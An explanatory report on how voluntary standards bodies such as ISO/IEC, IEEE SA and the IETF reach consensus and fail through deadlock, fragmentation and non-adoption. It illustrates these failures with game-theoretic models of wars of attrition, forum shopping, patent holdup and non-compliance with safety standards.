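# Coordination failures in voluntary AI standard-setting bodies

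## How voluntary standards bodies decide and how they fail

A voluntary standards body is an organisation whose members jointly write technical rules that no law requires anyone to adopt. Engineers spent three years on a standard for ultrawideband radio, which sends data very fast over short distances, but disbanded their group in January 2006 without publishing one. Two camps of companies backed rival designs, and each camp was large enough to block the other's design but too small to get its own adopted.

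Nobody in that group had the authority to pick a winner, and even if somebody had picked one, nobody could have made the losing camp build to it. A standards body can have either of these problems without the other.

### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard, roughly, as a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi use that definition but note that some scholars also count rules from company groups and open-source communities. The wider definition is more useful here because companies unhappy with a recognised body often take their work elsewhere.

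ISO and IEC are formal bodies with countries as members. Each country has one vote, which its national standards organisation casts. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe.

Professional and open bodies draw on engineers and companies directly. IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, lets individuals vote on some projects and organisations on others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, has no members, and anyone may join a working group's mailing list and take part in its discussions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has organisations as members.

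Industry consortia are groups of companies, usually paying members, that want a particular specification written. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, trace their boom to the late 1980s, when many companies thought the older bodies were too slow. Founders of a consortium look for partners who already share their interests, whereas the older bodies sought a balance of interests. The American Society for Testing Materials, founded in 1902, never let producers outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. The boundaries between these types of standards body are loose, and Farrell and Simcoe's economics survey, *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), counts the IETF and W3C as consortia.

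### From proposal to adoption

A standards project needs approval before it can start. In 2026 ISO and IEC adopted a single rulebook for the first time. Under it, a new proposal needs two-thirds of the votes of a committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to do its work (ISO/IEC, 2026). At least four or five of those countries, depending on the committee's size, must also nominate experts. An IEEE project needs authorisation from the association's Standards Board, and this authorisation lapses after four years under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. An IETF working group starts from a charter that sets its scope. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026) proposes updated rules for forming and running these groups.

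In ISO and IEC, a working group of experts then writes a draft. National bodies get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The committee circulates new drafts until its chair judges that the members agree, or until it abandons the work.

Most bodies then hold a vote. ISO and IEC send an "enquiry draft" to all national bodies for twelve weeks. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee normally sends out a final draft for a six-week vote. IEEE SA recruits a separate balloting group by open invitation. Under its *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. Anyone who votes no should say what wording would change their vote. The drafters reply to each objection in writing,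 then send the voters the changed draft and any unresolved objections. In the IETF, a working group's chair issues a "last call" on the mailing list and then declares, without a ballot, whether the group has agreed.

Participants who lose a decision can appeal, but the permitted grounds differ widely between bodies. An IETF objector can argue that the group did not properly consider the objection, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the work. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* describes a two-month limit for bringing the case and a route that runs from the chairs to the responsible area director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board. IEEE SA hears only procedural appeals, and its Standards Board will not overrule a committee on a technical question.

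Standards bodies publish standards so that they will be adopted, but adoption is the stage they control least. The IETF requires some adoption before it gives a specification its highest grade, "Internet Standard". The specification must already have several independent implementations that work together, and there must be substantial experience of running them. ISO and IEC don't require this before publishing a standard.

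### What counts as agreement

All these bodies say they work by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and none requires unanimity. They test for consensus differently, and the size of a blocking minority (a group large enough to stop any proposal but too small to pass its own) also varies.

ISO and IEC use two tests in turn. The first applies while a committee is drafting and requires consensus, defined as the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests". This definition leaves much to interpretation by the committee's leadership, which decides whose opposition is important enough to count. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve opposition that does count, but it need not succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

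To pass a ballot, a draft needs votes in favour from at least two-thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. ISO explains that the limit on negative votes brings in countries that took no part in writing the draft. More than a third of the participating members voting, or more than a quarter of all the countries voting, can therefore block a draft.

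The draft standard for Microsoft's Office Open XML file format failed its first ballot in September 2007. Delegates then met to work through the comments, and countries had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft then passed, with 75 percent of participating members in favour and 14 percent of all votes negative.

IEEE SA requires 75 percent approval among those who vote yes or who vote no with comments. At least 75 percent of the balloting group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30 percent of the returned ballots may be abstentions. Low turnout and abstentions make it much easier to block a standard. If 75 people in a balloting group of 100 respond and 22 of them abstain, 53 votes remain, and 14 objectors are enough to hold approval below 75 percent. If one company is behind the objections, IEEE SA can treat this as dominance, which it defines to include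 using leverage to hinder progress. The default remedy is to merge the company's votes into one. This rule would be harder to use against a coalition of independent companies with a shared objection.

In principle, at least, the IETF does not decide by counting votes. Its test is "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains with two deliberately extreme cases. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of active experts discuss one member's alternative, then settle on a well-understood algorithm. The disappointed member recruits a hundred colleagues to post in favour of the alternative, but none of them can add anything when the chair asks. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the experts' choice.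 The test in both cases is whether the group has considered and answered the objection, which numbers alone cannot show.

The rule also has a practical basis, because a body without members has no electorate and a vote would reward whoever brought the most people. But it depends heavily on the chair. Resnick concedes that the second case may be the hardest call a chair faces, and that an appeal body would struggle to sort it out. The essay is also guidance and changes no IETF procedure. Resnick wrote it partly because working groups had drifted towards voting. In July 2026, IETF participants circulated a draft, *Making Decisions in the IETF* (IETF, 2026), that quotes the older guidance, under which the "dominant view" should generally prevail and 51 percent is not enough. So there are still two rather different ideas of rough consensus.

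### Deciding and enforcing

It is easy to describe all of these bodies as lacking authority and leave it there. But "authority" covers two powers.

One kind of power is the ability to decide what the standard contains. A tiebreaker, which is a person, body or rule that can settle questions the members cannot, provides some of this power. An owner, which is a company or small group that controls a specification, has more because it can set the content alone. The other kind is enforcement power, the ability to penalize those who break the standard, such as through a fine, expulsion or loss of market access.

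A chair who calls consensus has some power over the outcome, though less than it may seem. The chair can move past an objection that the group has answered, but that power does not extend to choosing between two designs when the group is evenly split. Resnick mentions IETF groups that tossed a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first, and insists that the coin did not settle the outcome.

An IETF standard tells people how to do something if they want to do it, and *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) disclaims "any attempt to police its usage". Farrell and Simcoe find that standards bodies typically lack enforcement power and rely on persuasion and the incentive to adopt what others adopt.

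| Body | Can someone settle the content if members are split? | Can it penalise those who ignore the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC | In part: leaders judge consensus on drafts, but cannot override a failed ballot | No |
| CEN, CENELEC | No: national members vote | No, though regulators enforce laws that the standards support |
| IEEE SA | No: the Standards Board reviews procedure | No |
| IETF | In part: chairs call rough consensus, subject to appeal | No |
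| Industry consortium | Depends on the founders' agreement | Rarely, unless adopters need its licence |
| Company that owns a platform | Yes | Yes, on its own platform |
| Government regulator | Yes, if the law lets it choose | Yes |

The organization that writes a standard may not have the power to make others use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, CEN and CENELEC write the standards, but public authorities enforce the law. If a company follows these standards, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company can also own a specification outright even though nobody else wants to use it.

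### Three ways to fail

In a deadlock, no proposal can gain the required support, and work stops or drags on. Some apparent deadlocks come from a badly worded question. Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, then asks the same about format B, hears objections to both, and concludes that the group is stuck. Asking whether anyone *cannot live with* format A might have settled it, since many of the objections were only preferences. The ultrawideband deadlock was different because both sides had a great deal to lose.

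Deadlines end a deadlock without resolving it. The Chief Executive's office at ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached its final approval stage within 36 months, though the project can get one extension of up to a year. Cancellation frees participants' time but leaves the field without a standard.

Fragmentation is the division of a field among competing standards or standards bodies. It can follow deadlock, when each camp leaves to publish its own version, or happen before anyone has seriously tried to agree. The backers of Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two rival video discs, each set up their own forum. ISO and IEC allow a mild form of fragmentation. A committee that cannot agree on a full standard may publish a lower-grade document called a Technical Specification, and competing specifications may coexist. Variety is not always a failure. Several image formats survive side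 by side because they suit different uses and most software reads all of them. Fragmentation is a serious problem where people need to use the same system, or where a company can pick whichever rule is easiest to meet.

Non-adoption occurs when a body publishes a standard but its intended users do not follow it. ISO's attempt to set standards for the internet is a well-known case. ISO had procedures, recognition and finished documents, but engineers built on other standards. Roberts and Ziosi attribute ISO's lack of success to the support for newer organisations such as the IETF.

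A missing decision-maker is the natural suspect in a deadlock, and a missing enforcer in non-adoption. Fragmentation could come from either.

Slowness by itself is not a coordination failure. Yates and Murphy describe an American committee that began revising a standard for measuring radio noise from electrical equipment in 1987. Members voted on eleven drafts, one of them in four versions, and a small group answered every comment. The standard came out in 1991. When a further revision drew two negative votes out of 28, from AT&T and the Federal Communications Commission, the committee removed the disputed test option for more study and published the rest. The process was slow, but it produced a text that nearly all the members could accept.

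Delay does harm, and a long enough delay amounts to failure. ISO/IEC tell committees to cancel or convert a project if it will finish so late that the market adopts something else. It helps to judge a slow group by whether its disagreements are getting fewer and whether anyone will still want the result.

### Compatibility and safety

Whether companies follow a published standard depends heavily on its purpose. A compatibility standard lets products work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt it. Railway gauge is the textbook case, because a company that lays track to a different width mostly hurts itself. Farrell and Simcoe count about 43 percent of American National Standards as compatibility standards, and much of the remainder deals with safety and performance measurement. Companies may still fight bitterly over which compatibility standard to have, because one of them holds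 the patents or has a head start on the product. But the losers usually have good reason to follow the standard that wins.

A safety standard limits harm, but often the company that adopts it bears the cost while others benefit. A company may therefore agree with the entire standard and still do better by leaving the expense to its competitors. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that such standards typically need outside pressure from regulation, reputation or customers who demand certification.

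The problem predates modern standards bodies. After a series of boiler explosions on American riverboats, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes and published standards for steam boilers in 1836. Boiler makers and shipowners could ignore the standards until they became law in 1852.

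## Models of deadlock among parties who all want a standard

Companies that would all gain from a common standard can still fail for years to agree on one. Economists have modelled this since the 1980s, and the simplest models include only two companies and two designs.

### The battle of the sexes

Suppose two companies each have a design, and their products will work together only if both build the same one. Economists call this game the "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. In each cell below, the first number is company 1's payoff and the second is company 2's.

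| | Company 2 builds design 1 | Company 2 builds design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 builds design 1 | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Company 1 builds design 2 | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

Both companies prefer either matching cell to a mismatch. Each matching cell is a Nash equilibrium because neither company gains by switching alone, so nobody has to enforce the standard. The companies disagree only about which standard to adopt. In general, each gets *a* if its own design wins and *b* if the rival's does, with *a* > *b* > 0.

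If the companies choose at the same moment without talking, they may well choose different designs. In one equilibrium, both randomise, and each builds its own design with probability 10/16. They then match only 47 percent of the time, and each expects a payoff of 3.75. That is well below the 6 a company gets by accepting the other's design, so both have good reason to talk first.

The gap between *a* and *b* is the vested interest. Patents and head starts widen it. Farrell and Simcoe note in their survey that existing customers also widen it if a new design would force them to upgrade. Companies also fight over which parts of a system to standardise, since each wants to keep its own speciality out of the common rules. The networking start-up Ember allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep its speciality out of their standards.

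### Waiting for the other side to give way

Suppose the two companies sit on a committee that can adopt a standard only if both agree. They are in a war of attrition, in which either can concede at any time and neither earns anything until one does. Assume for now that the companies cannot pay each other or blend their designs, and that both discount future payoffs at an annual rate *r*.

A company that concedes now gets *b*. Waiting for a short time *dt* costs it *rb·dt*, because *b* arrives later. But if the rival concedes at a rate *h*, there is a chance *h·dt* that the company gets *a* instead of *b*, and this chance is worth *h(a − b)·dt*. If the gain were larger than the cost, nobody would concede yet. If it were smaller, both would concede immediately. For the contest to continue with both sides willing to do either, the two must be equal:

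*rb = h(a − b)*, so *h = rb/(a − b)*.

Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2*h*, and the mean delay is 1/(2*h*), or *(a − b)/(2rb)*.

If *r* = 0.1, *a* = 10 and *b* = 6, each side concedes at a rate of 0.15 per year, and the mean delay is 3.3 years. About two in five such contests would outlast the 36-month limit that ISO and IEC set for their projects, and more than one in five would last over five years. Each side expects a payoff of 6, the same as it would get by conceding on the first day. If the two sides tossed a coin on the first day, each would expect a payoff of 8.

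Waiting therefore reduces the two companies' combined expected payoff by 4, which is also the difference between winning and losing. The expected loss from delay equals this difference for any *a* and *b*.

With *b* = 9, the mean delay falls to about 0.6 years, and each side's expected payoff is 9, compared with 9.5 from a coin toss. A smaller vested interest shortens the contest and reduces the payoff lost to delay, and some remedies work by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009; final version 2012) discusses two. Requiring patent holders to license on reasonable terms lowers the winner's payoff and probably raises the loser's. Starting early, before companies have products to protect, also helps, but engineers then know less about what people will need. For example, the designers of the internet's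 addressing system started early and provided too few addresses.

Making delay more painful helps less than one might expect. If *r* doubles to 0.2, the mean delay halves, but each year of delay does twice the harm, and each side still expects 6. Farrell and Simcoe get the same result in a richer model. They also doubt that more frequent meetings help much when the members are really bargaining. In 1994 the IEC reported that it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 percent, but that the time for preparing and developing drafts had hardly changed.

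A deadline that simply cancels the project has a similar weakness. Both sides still want a standard afterwards, so they may start again unless they can commit to giving up.

The game also has equilibria with no delay. If everybody expects company 1 never to concede, company 2 does best to concede immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications may once have been in company 1's position. A recognised leader can prevent deadlock without formal power to decide, so long delays occur in contests between rough equals.

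### Committees, markets and mixtures

Companies can also skip the committee and launch their products. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two routes. In its model of the market, two companies do not talk, and each can irrevocably adopt a design. They reach a common standard if one moves first and the other follows, but both may move at the same time with different designs. In the model, the committee reaches a common standard more often but takes longer. It does better overall, even allowing for the value of speed.

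They then combined the committee and the market, letting companies negotiate while leaving each free to go ahead alone. In the model, this combination does better than the committee, and therefore better than the market, presumably because a launch can end a stalemate that talking would prolong. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict over designs, the more closely the combination resembles an ordinary committee.

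The committee beats the market, but that is a rather low bar. Farrell and Simcoe point out that Farrell and Saloner's analysis also implies that an immediate random choice beats the committee when the two sides are in symmetric positions. The random choice also beats the committee in the worked example, 8 against 6.

Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, dispute that committees and markets can be usefully ranked. In their model, the payoff from a standard fluctuates, and companies cannot recover the cost of adopting one. The two companies negotiate as long as neither would gain by going first. As soon as one would, it launches and the other follows. A company's expected payoff during the negotiation equals its discounted payoff when the market takes over, so on average neither route is better.

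This equality comes largely from the type of equilibrium. In a war of attrition, a side that is willing either to wait or to concede must expect to do equally well either way, which is also why each company in the worked example expects exactly 6. A third method, such as a coin toss, might still beat both. But Delaney and Driouchi make a fair point that a company with a profitable product ready to sell has little reason to stay in a slow committee.

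### When waiting reveals quality

In the worked example, waiting achieves nothing because neither side has anything to learn. Farrell changed this in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (1996) by giving the companies private information. Farrell and Simcoe developed the idea into the fullest model of the trade-off between speed and quality.

In one model, two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not of their rival's. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the other gets *Lq*, with *W* larger than *L*. The model defines vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, so payoffs of 10 and 6 give a *v* of two-thirds. Because even the loser benefits from a good standard, a sponsor with a poor proposal concedes early, knowing that its rival's is probably better, while a sponsor with a good proposal holds out. If the two qualities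 are independent, the better proposal always wins. The drawback is delay, which grows with *v* and disappears as *v* approaches zero.

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal and can only decide how long to let the contest run before picking a winner at random. This works better than it sounds, because weak proposals have usually dropped out by then. A rival that is still holding out probably has a much better proposal, and the sponsor of a weak one would rather share in the benefits of that proposal than hold on for a 50 percent chance of winning with its own.

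The table applies their formulas to a simple case where quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and *r* is 0.1. The percentages compare the sponsors' joint expected payoff with what they would get by adopting the better proposal immediately.

| Winner's payoff to loser's | Coin toss at the start | Wait until one side concedes | Neutral party steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
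| 10 to 9 | 75% | 97% (mean wait 3 months) | 97% (after 1.2 years) |
| 10 to 6 | 75% | 85% (mean wait 1.5 years) | 89% (after 1.4 years) |
| 30 to 10 | 75% | 69% (mean wait 4.5 years) | 82% (after 10 months) |

A coin toss at the start selects a proposal of average quality instead of the better of the two, so it scores 75 percent whatever the stakes. Waiting scores higher than the coin toss as long as winning is worth less than about 2.4 times as much as losing. The neutral party does at least as well as both methods in every row. It helps most when the stakes are high, and it should also step in sooner in those cases.

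These numbers depend on how widely quality varies. If a few proposals may be far better than the rest, a rival that keeps holding out may have one of them, so it can be worth waiting indefinitely. Farrell and Simcoe work through one such case, the Pareto distribution, where the best policy is either never to intervene or to toss the coin immediately, depending on the vested interest and on how extreme the best proposals can be.

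In practice, the neutral party could be a government agency that promises to choose by a certain date if the industry has not, neutral committee members who hold the deciding votes, or a large customer or platform owner that bypasses the committee and starts the market on its own. The model does not require any of them to commit to a date in advance, because when the best moment arrives, the neutral party prefers stopping the contest to letting it run.

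### The case for having no tiebreaker

A defender of consensus can reply that the delay helps the committee judge competing designs. Every sponsor will say its own design is better, so a sponsor's willingness to endure delay is more credible evidence of quality than its claims.

Waiting can also protect a minority with strong reasons to object. *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) models a committee that must reach consensus on one of two alternatives. Members who care more hold out longer, so the group may pick the right alternative more often than it would by simple majority, which gives a mild preference the same weight as an intense one.

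Time may also improve the options. Updegrove (2006), in *Standards Wars*, warns that standardising too early can lock an industry into an inferior technology. In Simcoe's (2010) model in *Standard Setting Committees*, proposals improve while the committee argues, so some delay is efficient. The delay becomes excessive only if members have a stake in particular designs and compensating each other is costly.

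Parties whose proposals lose have to accept the result. According to Belleflamme (2000), deliberation gives formal standards more legitimacy as well as higher quality. Farrell and Simcoe concede that an openly random decision could put adoption at risk, and that a formal rule for random choice might attract weak proposals.

This is a serious case, but much of it assumes that the side with the better proposal is willing to wait longer. Small companies are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all, so a war of attrition may favour the large companies' proposals. The argument about dissenters has the same weakness, because a veto also helps companies that are protecting their sales, and they can hold out just as long as companies with sound technical objections.

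Waiting also reveals little if both sides already know the same things. If the two proposals' qualities are perfectly correlated, each sponsor can infer the quality of its rival's proposal from that of its own, and Farrell and Simcoe find that the contest causes delay without selecting the better proposal. The same happened in the worked example, where 3.3 years of waiting brought no benefit. Even when waiting does select the better proposal, the longest waits occur when both proposals are good, which is often when the choice between them matters least.

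In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a hard contest over the standard gives companies less incentive to improve their designs than a coin toss would, because delay reduces the value of winning. Improving a proposal that still loses does harm, because its sponsor holds out longer. A company has the strongest incentive when it knows from the start that it will set the standard, but its rivals then have no reason to develop anything.

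On balance, these arguments justify only a limited wait. A tiebreaker who lets the contest run first keeps much of the selection and avoids the longest delays. When vested interest is small, though, a tiebreaker adds almost nothing, as the first row of the table shows. Using one also carries risks. The tiebreaker in the model has no stake in the result, but real users, customers and governments usually have some stake and may be poor judges of technology.

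The argument about dissenters is the strongest, but a standard-setting body can address it without giving anyone a permanent veto. It can require an answer to every substantial objection before anyone breaks the tie.

### How a supermajority rule creates vetoes

In the two-company models, consensus means unanimity, but most real bodies set a voting threshold. Under a 75 percent rule like IEEE SA's, 26 no votes in 100 are enough to block a proposal.

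| Yes votes needed out of 100 | No votes that block | Most camps that can each hold a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2 |
| 67 | 34 | 2 |
| 75 | 26 | 3 |
| 90 | 11 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

When two camps each vote as a bloc, a simple majority rule produces deadlock only on an exact tie. A 75 percent rule produces deadlock whenever the larger camp has less than 75 percent of the votes.

The voting threshold also limits what neutral members can do. Suppose two camps are equal in size and a neutral group sides with one of them. Out of 100 votes, the neutral group needs 2 to pass a proposal under simple majority, 34 under a two-thirds rule, and 50 under a 75 percent rule. A few independent experts will therefore not break a deadlock in a body with a 75 percent rule unless they persuade members of either camp to change their votes.

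Lowering the approval threshold would reduce deadlocks but might lead to more standards that few people use. Farrell and Simcoe's survey suggests that, because standards bodies typically cannot enforce what they publish, a large majority may act as a signal that members intend to adopt the standard. A 55 percent vote is a much weaker signal, and the other 45 percent may build something else.

### What the models leave out

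**Side payments.** In the worked example, the winner could pay the loser 2. Each would then have 8, so they would have no reason to fight over who wins. Simcoe's model allows for concessions in which the winner gives up more than the loser gains. If the loser received only half of what the winner gave up, the winner could give up 2.67 and the loser would gain 1.33. Each would then have 7.33, which is still better than the 6 they expect from waiting.

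Farrell and Simcoe give a partly legal explanation for why companies don't simply pay each other to agree. Consumers seldom take part in the negotiations, and competitors who made such payments could face antitrust trouble. Payments could also encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being bought off. Licensing promises are a more acceptable substitute, but "reasonable" terms are hard to define.

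**Compromise designs.** A war of attrition has only two possible outcomes, but engineers can often find a third. The committee working on the V.42 modem standard broke an impasse by including both rival protocols. Another committee wrote incompatible options into X.25, a standard for data networks, to satisfy companies that already had systems in use. Such compromises weaken the standard, because two products can both follow it and still fail to work together. But they can make it cheaper to build converters between the products, which may be the best available result when neither side will move.

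Farrell and Simcoe extend their model to more than two sponsors, all but one of whom must concede. Each sponsor is willing to wait as long as before, but the committee now has to wait for more of them to concede. Under the assumptions behind the 10-to-6 row of the table, a third proposal raises the mean wait from 1.5 years to 2.9. The extension still assumes that each sponsor acts alone. In real committees, camps merge and trade support, which could shorten the contest or leave two large blocs entrenched.

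These models cover a single contest, but the same companies meet in many committees over many years. Two companies that took turns winning would each average 8 per standard, the same as with a coin toss but with less risk of a bad run. However, the company that wins today may not give way next time, a problem Farrell and Simcoe cite as an obstacle to vote trading. Repetition can also make companies more stubborn, since rivals may expect a company that concedes early to concede again. A model of a single contest cannot show which effect is stronger.

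In all these committee models, the loser also stays until the end and then builds the winner's design, but a voluntary body cannot guarantee that the loser will do either.

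## Models of forum shopping, leaving and non-compliance

The loser in the two-company example could turn down the 6 it would get by building the winner's design and launch its own. If it wins the market, it gets 10. If the market splits and incompatible products are worthless, it gets 0, so leaving is better only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If half of a split market is still worth 5, the chance only has to be above 20 percent.

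How easily the loser leaves therefore depends on how much customers value compatibility. Farrell and Simcoe think separate forums for rival designs work well when customers want variety and converters are cheap. When compatibility matters a lot, the camps may instead commit more and more to their own designs and end up in a standards war.

A company that dislikes one standards body can usually find another without difficulty. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) reports that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003. Companies can also found a new body fairly cheaply if they dislike all the existing ones.

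### A friendly body or a credible one

A company that expects to lose can also avoid the contest from the start by forum shopping, which means choosing the standards body most likely to approve its proposal. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains that many sponsors don't choose the most lenient body because they want people to use their standards, and endorsement from a body that approves everything won't persuade people to do so.

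Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the basic model. A user who adopts the standard gains *a* + *b* + *c*, compared with doing without it:

- *a* is the strength of the proposal, which everyone knows.
- *b* is hidden quality, which only the standards body can discover, by studying the proposal.
- *c* is the value of any concession from the sponsor, such as free use of its patents.

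The sponsor chooses a body and a concession, the body decides whether to endorse the proposal, and users decide whether to adopt it. Each body gives weight *α* to the sponsor's profit *π*, and endorses the proposal if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *a* + *b* + *c* is the benefit to users. A body with *α* = 0 endorses only proposals that benefit users, while one with a high *α* also endorses some that leave them worse off. Users know this, so they adopt a proposal only if the average proposal the body endorses would benefit them.

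Take a proposal with *a* = −4 and no concession, and let *b* be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10.

| Body endorses if *b* is at least | Chance of endorsement | Users' average gain if endorsed | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (endorses everything) | 100% | −4 | No |
| −2 | 60% | 0 | Yes, just |
| 4 (endorses only what benefits users) | 30% | 3 | Yes |

The sponsor does best with the middle body because it is the friendliest one whose endorsement still persuades users. If *a* were −2, the sponsor could use a friendlier body and have an 80 percent chance of endorsement.

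A concession worth 1 to users would raise the weaker proposal's chance from 60 to 70 percent, which is worthwhile if it costs the sponsor less than a seventh of its profit. The same concession would raise the stronger proposal's chance from 80 to 90 percent, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than a ninth of the sponsor's profit. Lerner and Tirole show more generally that sponsors of weaker proposals concede more and choose more credible bodies.

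Forum shopping can be fairly harmless. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the standard is very attractive. But the users in their model know how lenient each body is, and would themselves be hurt by a bad standard. A company that adopts a safety standard may prefer a lenient body because its rules cost less to follow, while the public bears the risk and cannot reject the standard.

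Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They scored each body out of four for how much it favoured sponsors, based on whether it was a special interest group, admitted only companies, used simple majority voting and dated from after 1995. Bodies that favoured sponsors more demanded fewer concessions (correlation −0.53). The pattern was clearer in fields with many competing bodies, as one would expect if sponsors shop around.

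This evidence is indirect, because Chiao and colleagues compared rulebooks and did not observe sponsors choosing between bodies. Their sample came from existing lists and omits bodies that had already failed. Only 9 percent of the bodies had a mechanism for resolving disputes. Those that made it binding scored 0.4 on average for favouring sponsors, against 1.6 for the rest. This matters for anyone who wants to add a tiebreaker, because if the model is right, sponsors with strong proposals will tend to avoid bodies that require binding dispute resolution.

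The model also allows a sponsor to apply only once. In practice, a rejected sponsor can try again elsewhere, and if users see only the successful attempt, they should trust the endorsement less. *Certifying New Technologies* extends the analysis to cases where new information arrives later and a standard may get a "second chance".

In *Institutional aspects of standardization*, Werle (2000) found comparatively little conflict between standards bodies over who should cover what, even though many new bodies had appeared.

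### Patents as vetoes

A company that leaves a committee keeps its patents. If the standard uses a method the company has patented, the company can refuse to license it or charge a high price, and the committee cannot prevent this by a vote.

Simcoe analyses this as an "anticommons", in which many parties can each keep others out of a shared resource, so too few people use it. The reverse happens in the tragedy of the commons, where farmers overgraze a shared pasture because each bears only part of the damage. Underuse is especially wasteful for a compatibility standard, which does not wear out and becomes more valuable as more people use it.

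The problem gets worse as the number of owners grows, even if none of them refuses outright. Suppose 120 companies would use a standard if it were free, and every dollar added to the total fee makes ten of them decide against it. Each owner sets the fee that earns it the most, given what the others charge.

| Patent owners | Fee each charges | Total fee | Companies that adopt | Owners' combined income |
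|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | 40 | $320 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 | 30 | $270 |
| 5 | $2 | $10 | 20 | $200 |

Each owner ignores the income that the other owners lose because of its fee. If the five owners agreed on a total fee of $6, they would earn 80 percent more and three times as many companies would adopt the standard.

Standards bodies try to prevent patent holders from demanding excessive fees by making participants disclose relevant patents and promise reasonable or free licences. Before publishing a standard, a body can also threaten to change it to avoid a patent. That threat loses its force once companies have built products to the standard, and licensing promises do not bind companies that never took part.

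Chiao and colleagues describe two disputes over undisclosed patents. In 1992, a standards body that included Dell approved a standard for faster computer graphics after members certified that they knew of no patents the standard would infringe. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Dell began asserting a patent only after companies had sold 1.4 million computers using the standard. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against those companies. Rambus, which designs memory technology, left its standards body in 1996 after disclosing only one patent filing, and later sued three manufacturers. The manufacturers accused Rambus of fraud and won at trial, but an appeals court interpreted the duty to disclose very narrowly and ruled for Rambus.

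In either body, a tiebreaker could have chosen between designs but could not have made Dell or Rambus give up a patent claim. Even a compatibility standard may therefore need a court or regulator to enforce it. Simcoe notes that leaving enforcement to individual companies works poorly, because a company that wins lower fees in court may win them for its competitors too.

### Why compatibility and safety standards differ

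Patents aside, a compatibility standard largely enforces itself, because a company that switches alone loses out even if nobody catches it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, attribute the difference between standards that enforce themselves and those that don't to the type of side effect involved. When the value of a product depends on how many others use it, companies face a coordination game. When a company's conduct harms others, as pollution does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting although all would do better if nobody did. Holznagel and Werle make a similar distinction between coordination, which works through voluntary agreement, and regulation.

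Formally, whether a company complies depends on how much it gains by complying, given how many others comply. With a compatibility standard, this gain rises as others join and becomes positive once enough of them have, but with a pure safety standard it stays negative however many others comply.

Standards bodies check compatibility only lightly. Simcoe describes "plug fests", where competitors connect their products to see whether they work together. Such testing may be enough if customers care a lot about compatibility. If they care less, a certification logo such as Wi-Fi's gives companies another reason to comply. Expelling a company that breaks the rules is an awkward penalty because it shrinks the network for everyone else.

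The main exception is a very large company, which may lose little by being incompatible with smaller rivals. Microsoft, for example, tied Java to its Windows technology, which threatened to split the programming language into incompatible versions.

### A worked example of non-compliance

Suppose an industry has five companies, and complying with a safety standard costs each of them 10 a year. Each company that complies gives every company, including itself, a benefit of 3, perhaps because the public trusts the industry more.

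| Companies that comply | Each complier gets | Each non-complier gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |

The companies do best together if all five comply. But a company's own compliance brings it 3 and costs it 10, so it is always better off by 7 if it doesn't comply. When four comply, each of the four nets 2. If one of them stops while the other three keep complying, it gets 9.

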